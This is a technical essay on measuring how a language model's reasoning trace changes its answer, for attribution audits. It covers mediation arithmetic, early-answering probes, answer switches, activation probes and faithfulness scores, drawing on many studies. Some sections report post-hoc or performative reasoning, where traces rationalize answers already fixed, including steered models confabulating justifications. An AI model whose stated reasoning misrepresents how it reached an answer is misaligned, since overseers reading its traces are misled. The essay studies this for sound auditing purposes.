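The split works in probabilities because the probability of y is an average over traces, which is not true of its log-odds. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* (Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem for medical trials, where it can change which treatment looks best. Suppose a model writes two kinds of trace equally often, and adding a message raises the probability of y from 0.1 to 0.5 after one kind and from 0.5 to 0.9 after the other. The overall probability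 then rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The probability rises by 0.4 in both cases and overall, but the log-odds rise by 2.20 in both cases and by only 1.69 overall.

A direct-answer attribution is π(y|x,∅) − π(y|x′,∅), which is neither of the two sums. It resembles the direct effect but uses an empty trace instead of the traces the model writes. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the term "controlled direct effect" for an effect with the intermediate step set to a chosen value. Here, that value is the empty trace. If a model always thinks before answering, the empty trace has nearly zero probability and contributes almost nothing to the reasoned answer. If the model sometimes skips thinking, the empty trace is one of the traces in the sum, and the direct-answer attribution describes those occasions.

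Attribution software can miss the mediated effect even when the auditor gives it a reasoned answer. To explain one statement in a response, ContextCite removes parts of the prompt while keeping all the earlier text of the response. If the statement is the final answer and the earlier text is the trace, its scores measure only direct effects given that one trace.

### A worked example

Suppose a multiple-choice question contains the line "A professor thinks the answer is B", and the auditor wants to know how much this hint affects the probability that the model answers B. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the model writes only two kinds of trace, one arguing for B and one for another option.

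| | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the trace argues for B | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability that it argues for another option | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Probability of answering B after a trace for B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability of answering B after a trace for another option | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the hint, the probability of B is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26. Without it, the probability is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135. The total effect of the hint is therefore 0.125, and it divides as follows:

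- **Direct effect:** 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.80) + 0.80 × (0.10 − 0.10) = 0.02.
- **Mediated effect:** (0.20 − 0.05) × 0.80 + (0.80 − 0.95) × 0.10 = 0.105.

Most of the hint's influence comes from making the model more likely to argue for B. Suppose the probability of B as a direct answer is 0.70 with the hint and 0.20 without it. The direct-answer attribution is then 0.50, four times the total effect on the reasoned answer. It has the right sign, but an auditor who relied on its size would overstate the hint's influence. In log-odds the ratio is smaller, about 2.8, so any claim about size has to specify the scale.

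The total effect can be divided into direct and mediated effects in more than one way. The auditor could instead measure the direct effect using the traces written without the hint. The direct effect would then be 0.005 and the mediated effect 0.12, with the same total. The two divisions differ by 0.015 because the hint both makes traces for B more common and makes the model more likely to answer B after such a trace. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* describes both divisions, which differ only in whether they count this interaction as direct or mediated.

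Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both kinds of effect with hints much like this one, using traces that did not mention the hint. They measured each effect from the unhinted starting point, which would give 0.005 and 0.105 in the example above and leave out the interaction. With a hint from a professor, direct and mediated effects were often similar in size, though which was larger varied by model and question set. Direct effects were generally larger when the hint was an answer in the prompt's metadata, and mediated effects were generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

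The two effects can also have opposite signs. When Zaman and Srivastava ran Qwen-3-32B in thinking mode with the metadata hint, the hint's mediated effect was negative, meaning that the traces the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. A direct-answer attribution could not have measured this, since it involves no trace.

The percentage of an effect that is mediated is also misleading when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. In Mahale's example, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is 0.40, so the total is 0.30 and the mediated share is 133%. If the two effects cancel exactly, the total is zero even though the part influences the answer in two ways. It is safer to report both effects with their signs.

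### When a direct-answer attribution transfers

The equation also shows when the cheap measurement would give the right result for the reasoned answer.

A direct-answer attribution transfers most clearly, in sign, order and size, when the trace makes no difference to the final answer. If π(y|x,z) equals π(y|x,∅) for every trace the model is likely to write, and the same is true of x′, the direct effect equals the direct-answer attribution. The mediated effect is zero because it doesn't matter which trace the model writes. This could happen if the model settles on an answer before writing its reasoning.

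A weaker condition is that reasoning changes the probabilities by a consistent rule, so that versions of the prompt with a higher direct probability of y also have a higher reasoned one. Suppose the direct probability is 0.70 for the full prompt, 0.50 without part A and 0.60 without part B, and the reasoned probabilities are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. A's attribution is then 0.20 for the direct answer and 0.30 for the reasoned one, while B's is 0.10 for both. The leave-one-out attributions agree in sign and order but not in size. The rule must also hold for the edited prompts, and checking the answers to the full prompt doesn't test that.

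The two attributions can also match by coincidence, when the direct and mediated effects add up to the right number. An auditor would then have no reason to expect a match on another prompt.

Even if the model writes the same traces with and without the part, making the mediated effect zero, the direct effect may still differ from the direct-answer attribution. For example, if every trace ends by stating an answer that the model simply copies, removing the part from the prompt after the trace is written has almost no effect on the answer. Similarly, *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that omitting one segment of a trace usually changes the answer little if the later text stays in place.

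### The same answer from different causes

None of these conditions follows from the model giving the same answer in both modes. Suppose another question contains the professor's hint and a table of figures, both pointing to B. Without room to calculate, the model can't make much use of the table, so it follows the hint. When it reasons, it works through the figures and nearly always ignores the hint. Assume also that the trace fully determines the final answer.

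| Version of the prompt | Probability of B, direct | Probability of B, reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the hint | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Without the table | 0.85 | 0.35 |

For the direct answer, the hint's attribution is 0.60 and the table's is 0.05. For the reasoned answer, the hint's is 0.02 and the table's is 0.55, all of it mediated. All four attributions are positive, but the ranking of the hint and the table reverses between the two answers.

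An auditor who compared only the answers to the full prompt would see the model choose B 90% of the time in both modes. The direct-answer attributions would then suggest that the main risk is a professor with a wrong opinion. But when the model reasons, as it does in ordinary use, a mistake in the table would do far more damage.

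## Measuring how the answer changes as the model reasons

The simplest check for an auditor is whether a model that gives 75 as its direct answer still gives 75 at the end of a reasoning trace. This takes much less computation than a second attribution, and it can show that the first attribution explains an answer the model doesn't normally give. The early-answering probe also collects answers partway through the trace.

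### The early-answering probe

The auditor needs a model whose trace they can read and edit. They then take these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the whole trace.
2. Cut a copy of the trace after its first sentence.
3. Close the thinking block at the cut and write the opening of an answer, as for a forced direct answer.
4. Record the model's answer, or the probability of each possible answer.
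5. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The series, called an answer trajectory, begins with the forced direct answer because a cut before the first sentence leaves an empty trace. In the retention thread, a trace of eight sentences might give 75, 75, 62, 75, 75, 70, 70, 70 and 70.

The procedure dates from 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues used it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to look for reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is fixed. They asked a 175-billion-parameter chat model to think step by step on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The method has hardly changed since, but these rates are weak evidence about current models because the traces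 averaged only four sentences and the model had no special training in long reasoning.

The spacing of the cuts affects what the probe finds, because wider spacing misses answers that come and go between cuts. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, counted traces in which a model held the right answer early but finished with a wrong one. Among 240 traces, they found five when they cut every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven when they cut every 256.

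The forced opening can also affect the answer. In some of the traces the researchers cut short, the model went on to answer without being forced. In those cases, the forced and unforced answers were either both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. The researchers consider this a small effect, but one disagreement in seven is a lot for an auditor studying a single prompt.

A model may also start reasoning again after its trace is cut. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the probe to arithmetic, limits each answer requested before the end of the trace to 16 tokens and excludes replies that resume the calculation. Otherwise the probe would count answers that the model had not yet worked out when the trace was cut.

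### Switches and brief flips

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of several open-weight models after every sentence and recorded the answer at each point. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of items across four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

The results differ greatly between the tasks, which the average doesn't show. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, with the options reduced to four. The numeric questions were mathematics problems whose answers fit in one token. In one of the other two tasks, the model wrote a query for a search tool, and in the other it picked one tool from a list.

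| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | The same, after smoothing | Switches per trace | The same, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The other models showed a similar pattern. The answer never changed on 50–68% of multiple-choice items, and every Qwen3 model kept its first choice of tool on at least 96% of items. On three harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the answer changed at least once on 61–73% of items.

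Many switches last only a sentence or two. In the retention example, the answer moves from 75 to 62 and straight back, perhaps because the second sentence discusses the bank's report. Datta and colleagues call it a transient answer flip when the answer changes and then changes back within three sentences. Qwen3-4B averaged about two flips per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three on numeric ones.

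Smoothing removes the flips by counting a new answer only after it has held for a set number of consecutive sentences. If that number is three, the 62 in the example never counts, and the 70 counts from its third appearance. This reduces the three switches in the raw trajectory (75 to 62, 62 to 75, and 75 to 70) to just the last one.

The headline figures seem to describe smoothed trajectories. Without smoothing, the share of all items on which the answer changed rises from 32% to about 37%, and the average number of tokens after the last switch, with the four tasks weighted equally, falls from about 760 to 550. The token average also appears to leave out items with no switch. If so, the tool-selection average is based on about a dozen items out of 1,000. The 32% is therefore more reliable than the token average, though it also depends on the mix of tasks. An auditor working with numeric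 answers should expect the answer to change on closer to 80% of items.

Smoothing is useful for deciding when to stop a model early, which was the purpose of the paper, but it can hide a late change of answer from an auditor. If the model works through a calculation and reaches 70 only in its last sentence, the smoothed trajectory would stay at 75 to the end. Raw switch counts can suggest a difference where there is none, because a trajectory that goes from 75 to 62 and back has changed twice even though its first and last answers agree. To find out whether the direct and reasoned answers match, the auditor should compare the first and last answers in the unsmoothed trajectory.

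A forced answer in the middle of a trace also shows only the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Zhou and colleagues took 90 partial traces from which a small model already gave the right answer. To each, they added a sentence claiming that the earlier work contained an error and that a particular wrong answer was correct. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning, almost the same as without the added sentence. Some brief flips may similarly occur because the latest sentence changes the forced answer and the rest of the trace soon reverses that change.

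An auditor can find out what answer a model would reach from a partial chain of reasoning by cutting the chain at several points and letting the model continue from each one. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, did this with seven open-weight models on competition mathematics, cutting wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" marked a new line of thought. The answers often settled quickly on problems the model got right and fluctuated on those it got wrong. This method takes far more computation than making the model answer immediately at each cut, because the model has to generate new reasoning every time.

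### What changes in accuracy add

*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (August 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that answers settle early. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba stopped Qwen3-14B after fixed numbers of tokens on 500 MMLU-Pro questions, this time with up to ten options each. If the model had already finished, they kept its own answer.

| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
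| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Full trace | 76.8% |

Accuracy rises by 26 points from no reasoning to the full trace, so the answer must have changed on at least 26% of the questions. The true share is higher because reasoning also makes some right answers wrong. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses in five models, including Qwen3-14B, at 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions and 7–11% of a harder set of graduate science questions. If Qwen3-14B also lost 4–5% here, reasoning must have corrected 30–31%, so about 35% of the answers changed. Changes from one wrong answer to another would add to that.

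Datta and colleagues tested the same model on their four-option version of MMLU-Pro and found that it switched answers at least once on 45% of the questions. The two results are compatible because a model can keep its first answer on more than half of the questions and still gain a great deal of accuracy on the rest. A 35% chance that the direct answer differs from the reasoned one is too high for an auditor to ignore.

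Averaging accuracy only over the traces still running at each point can make longer reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Models tend to finish easy questions early, so the remaining traces come from harder ones. Zhou and colleagues followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy among the traces still running fell by 8.3 points, although accuracy on the same traces, compared at successive cuts, rose by 8.5 points. The loss of easier problems lowered the average by 16.8 points. Keeping finished answers in the average, as Carlon and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

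### Swapped, shuffled and random traces

A change in the answer might have nothing to do with what the trace says. Adding several thousand tokens to the input puts the question further from the answer, and any text that looks like reasoning could affect the model's behavior. Both of these papers therefore replaced the original partial trace with three kinds of text of the same length:

- **A swapped trace** comes from a different question, so it reads like real reasoning about the wrong subject.
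- **A shuffled trace** contains the original tokens in random order.
- **A random trace** consists of tokens picked at random.

Ballon and colleagues compared the model's accuracy given each version with its accuracy given no trace. Full original traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points, depending on the model and the test. Random tokens changed it by between −3.9 and +4.2 points, so length alone explains very little. Swapped traces changed it by between −18.4 and +3.0 points. The drops may occur because a trace that supports option C on one question pushes the model toward an unrelated option C on another. Shuffled traces raised accuracy by 0.3 to 10.8 points, so some of the useful information is in the words themselves, which may include the answer, but most of it depends on their order.

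Carlon and colleagues found that swapped traces lowered accuracy by about 18 points compared with the originals, for both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Accuracy with shuffled and random traces was between the two. In a similar experiment in 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy.

Together, these controls show that the content of the trace changes the answer, on average over many questions, so the changes are unlikely to be just a side effect of longer input. An auditor can run the same controls on a single prompt. If a trace about another company's finances also moves the retention estimate from 75 to 70, the change probably doesn't come from reasoning about the thread.

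### Questions without a right answer

The retention question has no answer key, and neither do many other questions that auditors care about. Auditors cannot measure accuracy on these questions, so they have to compare the answers instead.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey on affordable housing to measure how models' choices change when they also give explanations. Three models answered as residents with a given political party and housing situation, saying whether they would support a new development near their home or two miles away. Each model either gave only its choice, chose and then explained briefly, or explained first and then chose. The researchers compared 360 choices in each explanation format with the matching choices given alone.

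| Model | Choices that differed with reasons first | Choices that differed with reasons afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 1.4% |

The last column shows how much of the difference is noise. An explanation written after a choice can't affect it, so the differences in that column come mainly from random sampling and the changed instructions. For Qwen and Gemma, giving reasons first clearly changed many choices. For Phi-4, about two-thirds of the 29.7% could have occurred anyway. These are ordinary chat models writing short explanations, so the rates may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

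When Phi-4 gave its reasons before choosing, 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. Its mean score stayed almost the same, so the average alone would have hidden these changes. Gemma's mean score fell by 0.36 on a four-point scale.

Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events. The model's forced answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two others. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 points, even though the two answers differed on a third of its questions. The paper concludes that the forecast is mostly set before the model reasons, which fairly describes the average. But on that third of questions, an auditor who computes attributions on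 the forced answer would be explaining a different answer from the one the model usually gives after reasoning.

They compared the forced answer with the most common of ten reasoned answers, which is much safer than comparing it with one. Suppose the auditor samples 20 traces for the retention thread, and 14 end in 75, four in 70 and two in 62. The direct answer of 75 matches 70% of them. Two reasoned answers drawn at random from the same distribution would match only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A single trace that ends in 70 is therefore weak evidence that reasoning changes the model's usual answer, but 14 of 20 ending in 70 would be strong evidence.

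### Why the rates differ

Reasoning changes the answer more often on tasks the model can't solve in a single step. Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition problems, which they made harder by including more numbers in the sum. At any given model size, reasoning changed the answer more often on the harder sums. Choosing a tool from a list, by contrast, often takes only one step because the request makes the right tool obvious. The number of possible answers probably matters too. A random guess among four options will match the reasoned answer a quarter of the time, but a guessed number will rarely match.

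Reasoning can change a model's answers a lot without making them much more accurate. In the 2023 experiments, a set of logic questions had the second-highest dependence on the trace, but reasoning improved accuracy on those questions by only one point.

**The model.** A larger model can answer more questions correctly without reasoning, which leaves fewer answers for reasoning to correct. On seven of the eight question sets in the 2023 study, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. But on most sets, models with fewer than 13 billion parameters changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model, probably because they couldn't use the reasoning well.

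Among newer models, size is a poor predictor of whether the answer changes during reasoning. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size across Qwen3 models from 4 to 30 billion parameters. On numeric questions, the answer changed at least once in 69–82% of traces from those models and in at least 90% of traces from gpt-oss-20b, which is within the same size range.

Model families also differ in when the answer settles. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. A Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The study kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer, so these figures describe when the answer changes, not how often.

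Instructions about how to reason can change the answer a model would give at a given point in its reasoning. Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. Accuracy after 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from traces that finished sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher in cases where neither version had finished by then. By 2,048 tokens, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Telling the model its exact token limit made no clear difference.

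The answer format can also produce a change unrelated to the question. Ballon and colleagues asked for a single letter, but Qwen3-8B wrote an answer box inside 27% of its traces. This biased its forced answer toward option A, and its accuracy dropped between 90% of the trace and the end. Someone reading only the trajectory might have concluded that further reasoning led the model away from the right answer. The total probability on valid options fell at the same point, so the check recommended earlier for direct answers would have revealed the problem.

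An auditor therefore can't apply a published switch rate to another model, task or prompt. It is better to measure the rate on the prompts in question, with the wording and reasoning settings that people use.

### What a changed or unchanged answer means for the attribution

Suppose the model gives 75 directly and usually gives 70 after reasoning. The direct-answer attribution of +51 points for the analyst's message explains why the model would have said 75, but its users usually receive 70. The auditor could instead measure how each message affects the probability that the model answers 70 directly. That would show how the messages support 70 before any reasoning, but the trace may have reached 70 by another route. If the model almost never answers 70 directly, there may also be little score to attribute.

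If the model's answer changes when it reasons, the analyst's message could still be the main cause of both answers. The change means only that the auditor has not yet explained the answer the model gives after reasoning.

If the model usually answers 75 both directly and after reasoning, the attribution at least concerns the same answer that the model gives after reasoning. But the model may still reach 75 for different reasons in the two modes, even if it also answers 75 wherever each trace is cut off. In the earlier example with the professor's hint and the table of figures, the model chose B equally often in both modes but relied on different inputs.

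## What an early answer shows about the rest of the reasoning

Suppose the auditor cuts a trace for the retention thread after its second sentence, and the model answers 75. The full trace also ends in 75, a few hundred words later. It is tempting to conclude that those words did no work, and that a direct-answer attribution therefore explains the reasoned answer too. Getting from the early 75 to that conclusion takes three separate claims:

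- **The answer is available.** Someone can get 75 out of the model at this point, by forcing an answer or by reading the model's internal state.
- **The answer is settled.** If the model continues reasoning from here, it will nearly always finish with 75.
- **The answer is fixed.** The model would finish with 75 even if the rest of the trace pointed to another number.

The early answer shows only that 75 is already available to the model. That answer could be a first guess that the model then checks and would drop if the check failed.

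Researchers use two terms for reasoning traces that contribute less to the answer than they appear to. Reasoning is post hoc if the model's answer was determined before the trace began. It is performative if the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

### When an answer becomes available

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace, using two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions.

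- **An activation probe** is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, and predicts which option the model will finally choose. The researchers trained theirs on traces cut at random points.
- **A forced answer** came from cutting the trace and comparing the model's probabilities for the four options, as in the early-answering probe.
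- **A text monitor** was another language model that read the partial trace and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one yet.

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad test of academic knowledge. On these, activation probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers think the difference arises because many MMLU questions need only recall, whereas GPQA questions need several steps.

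They also compared how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. In the table, a value near zero means the method and the monitor improved at about the same rate.

| Model and test | Activation probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

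The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, which still shows about half the gap on GPQA. The gap is only indirect evidence of performative reasoning, because the monitor can't identify an answer until the text indicates one. A model that has a good first guess and genuinely works through every option before stating it would also produce a gap.

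Activation probes and forced answers usually agreed on these two models, but they have different weaknesses. A forced answer comes from the model itself, though after an unusual interruption. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, activation probes improved along the trace while forced answers hardly did, so a forced answer can miss information already in the model. An activation probe doesn't change the text, but it needs access to the network and many labeled examples, and it may pick up information that the model never uses. It can also miss information that is there, since simpler probes that used the activations at a single token performed near chance and only probes that combined many tokens worked.

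Arithmetic provides the clearest cases in which the answer isn't available early. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out a solution, finding B first and then A. They trained a separate activation probe for every variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems.

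Before Qwen2.5-7B began its solution, the best probe identified B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. Once the model was writing, the best probes reached at least 97% for both. Accuracy rose a few tokens before each number appeared in the text, which suggests that the model was calculating as it wrote. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

Kudo and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the evidence for post-hoc reasoning, since much of that evidence comes from questions that models can answer from memory. They used synthetic problems, chosen so that the models would need the steps. The retention thread is probably somewhere between these extremes. Repeating the analyst's figure takes no calculation, but weighing four conflicting sources might take several steps.

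### Whether the model has settled on it

One of DeepSeek-R1's traces shows why a confident early answer may not be final. The question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The activation probe initially favored the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as the trace went through the options. At step 38, the difference between the two versions came up in the trace, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. An auditor who cut the trace just before that step would have found a confident answer that differed from the model's final one.

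On other questions, the probe was confident throughout. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, even though the probe was over 90% confident from the first step. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. The answer therefore seemed settled from the start in many traces, but in fewer than half, even though MMLU is the easier test.

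Boppana and colleagues also looked for points where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the rest. Those rates don't support the abstract's claim that such points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. The researchers also tested whether individual shifts and reconsiderations happened close together, and the results varied by model and test. A sentence such as "wait, let me reconsider" is therefore weak evidence about whether the answer is still undecided at that moment.

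Stopping early provides better evidence that many answers are settled before the model finishes reasoning. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. But these figures are averages over many questions. On the Python question, stopping at 80% confidence would have given the answer that the model later dropped.

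In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning questions. At each step, they compared whether the model had committed to the correct answer with whether that answer had appeared in the text. They measured commitment with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output calculation to its earlier layers to see which token each layer ranks highest, and counted the model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 30%. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, in which the model kept writing but the correct answer's probability barely changed.

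These percentages warrant caution. The method measures commitment to the correct answer, so it counts a model that is firmly committed to a wrong one as uncommitted. On MMLU-Pro, the agreement was about 90% for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters but 19% for the one with 14 billion. Such a large difference between similar models suggests that the measure partly reflects something else, perhaps how each model formats its answers. The paper also reports that in 85% of confabulated steps, the model had not committed at least two steps before the text gave the answer, so the label "confabulated" may cover several kinds of mismatch.

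Li and colleagues then tested whether the confabulated steps mattered. Cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. This mainly shows that an answer was more available there, since the comparison was between two early cuts, not with the finished trace. Replacing the text of such steps tests their importance more directly, and it changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered accuracy more. However, a useful check can seem unnecessary in this test if it finds no error. If the model checks a result of 75 and finds nothing wrong, replacing the check leaves 75 in place, but the check might have caught a mistake if there had been one.

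### Whether later reasoning could still change it

Testing whether a model's answer is fixed requires giving the model reasoning that supports a different answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small chat models and four sets of yes-or-no questions. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible.

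The researchers trained activation probes on the last token before the trace. They then took 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one version of each response, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis. In another, GPT-5 made small edits to the trace so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, where a probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

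| Task | Probe score before the trace | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.00 | 6% | 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.78 | 10% | 36% |
| Social norms | 1.00 | 0% | 14% |
| Sports | 0.96 | 10% | 42% |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and the model rarely needed the trace to reach it. Yet a misleading trace changed the answer in 78% of cases, so an answer that looked settled on this test was still open to change. The paper describes such answers as "held defeasibly".

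A further experiment tested whether the early signal influences the answer or only predicts it. For each task, the researchers subtracted the average activation before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. The result is a direction *w* in the space of activations. While the model wrote its response, they changed each activation *x* at one layer to

x + αw

where α sets the strength, positive for "yes" and negative for "no". This is called steering. It often reversed the model's answer, and did so more often than steering of the same strength in random directions.

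The steered traces show what post-hoc reasoning can look like. One model had correctly judged a sports statement about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered toward "yes", it claimed that Messi is a basketball player and therefore called the statement plausible. In another case, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. But the steering continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have pushed them directly toward "yes" or "no" instead of changing a belief they had formed earlier.

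The results were much weaker for gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model in the study. Its probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering reversed hardly more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace and depend more on the trace, though they allow that their steering method may be too weak for such models. The probe may also be part of the problem, since it used a single token and Boppana and colleagues had to combine many. Whatever the cause, the steering results for small chat models provide little evidence about whether a reasoning model's early answer is fixed.

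In the arithmetic problems, the final answer depended heavily on the written solution. Kudo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one problem into its run on another. Patching the written solution often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, but patching the problem statement had little effect. Because the text of the solution was kept the same, this test measures only the direct effect of the problem statement. Its indirect effect, through the written solution, must be large, because the model writes a different solution when the numbers change. A direct-answer attribution would miss nearly all of that indirect effect.

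For an attribution, the auditor has to repeat any such test on each edited prompt, because the model may settle on 75 immediately when the thread includes the analyst's message but need much more reasoning when it doesn't.

### Early answering as a faithfulness score

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, scored the faithfulness of four models' reasoning by comparing each model's direct answer with its answer at the end of a trace. A trace scores 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The argument is that a trace must have mattered if it changed the answer, but may be a rationalization if it didn't. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems with one trace each, the average scores were 0.54 for GPT-5.2, 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash.

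In this test, the same calculation is scored as faithful only if the model's first guess was wrong. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. Suppose its first guess is 62. In its trace, it halves 48 to get 24, adds 48 and 24, and answers 72, so the trace scores 1 (faithful). Now suppose its first guess is 72. It writes the same calculation to check the guess and answers 72, but the trace scores 0 (unfaithful), even though the calculation would have corrected a wrong guess in either case.

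The score therefore depends heavily on how good the model is without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 98% of the problems right after reasoning, so when its two answers differed, the direct answer was nearly always wrong. Its score of 0.44 implies that it got between 42% and 46% of the problems wrong when it answered directly. If it got better at arithmetic without reasoning, its faithfulness score would fall, even if it wrote the same traces and relied on them just as much.

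A score of 1 can also mislead. The answer may change because the program sampled a different token, the two prompts required different formats, or something irrelevant in the trace influenced the model. Mehta acknowledges that a trace can count as faithful and still contain logical errors, and that asking for the answer alone may change how the model processes the question.

Another result suggests a problem with the measurements. When Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.89, and with 20 traces it was 0.66. Mehta attributes this to overthinking, but errors in collecting or reading the answers seem a more likely cause. The model writes each trace separately, so sampling more of them should make the average more precise without moving it far.

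An auditor can test whether a model checks its first guess or rationalizes it by starting the trace with a wrong one, such as "My first guess is 62", and letting the model continue. The model should reach 72 if it checks the guess and stay at 62 if it only justifies it. The added sentence may itself affect the model, so it helps to try several wrong guesses and a correct one for comparison.

### When the model copies the last line

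Other tests insert errors into a finished trace and measure how often the answer changes. Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that these tests can be badly misleading when the trace ends with a line such as "The answer is 24".

In one experiment, Qwen 2.5-3B read worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and gave the final answer. Errors in the last third of the solution reduced accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third had almost no effect. Most of that drop came from corrupting the answer line, which the model was copying, rather than from errors in the last reasoning steps. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the reasoning in place, errors in the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop 19 times smaller.

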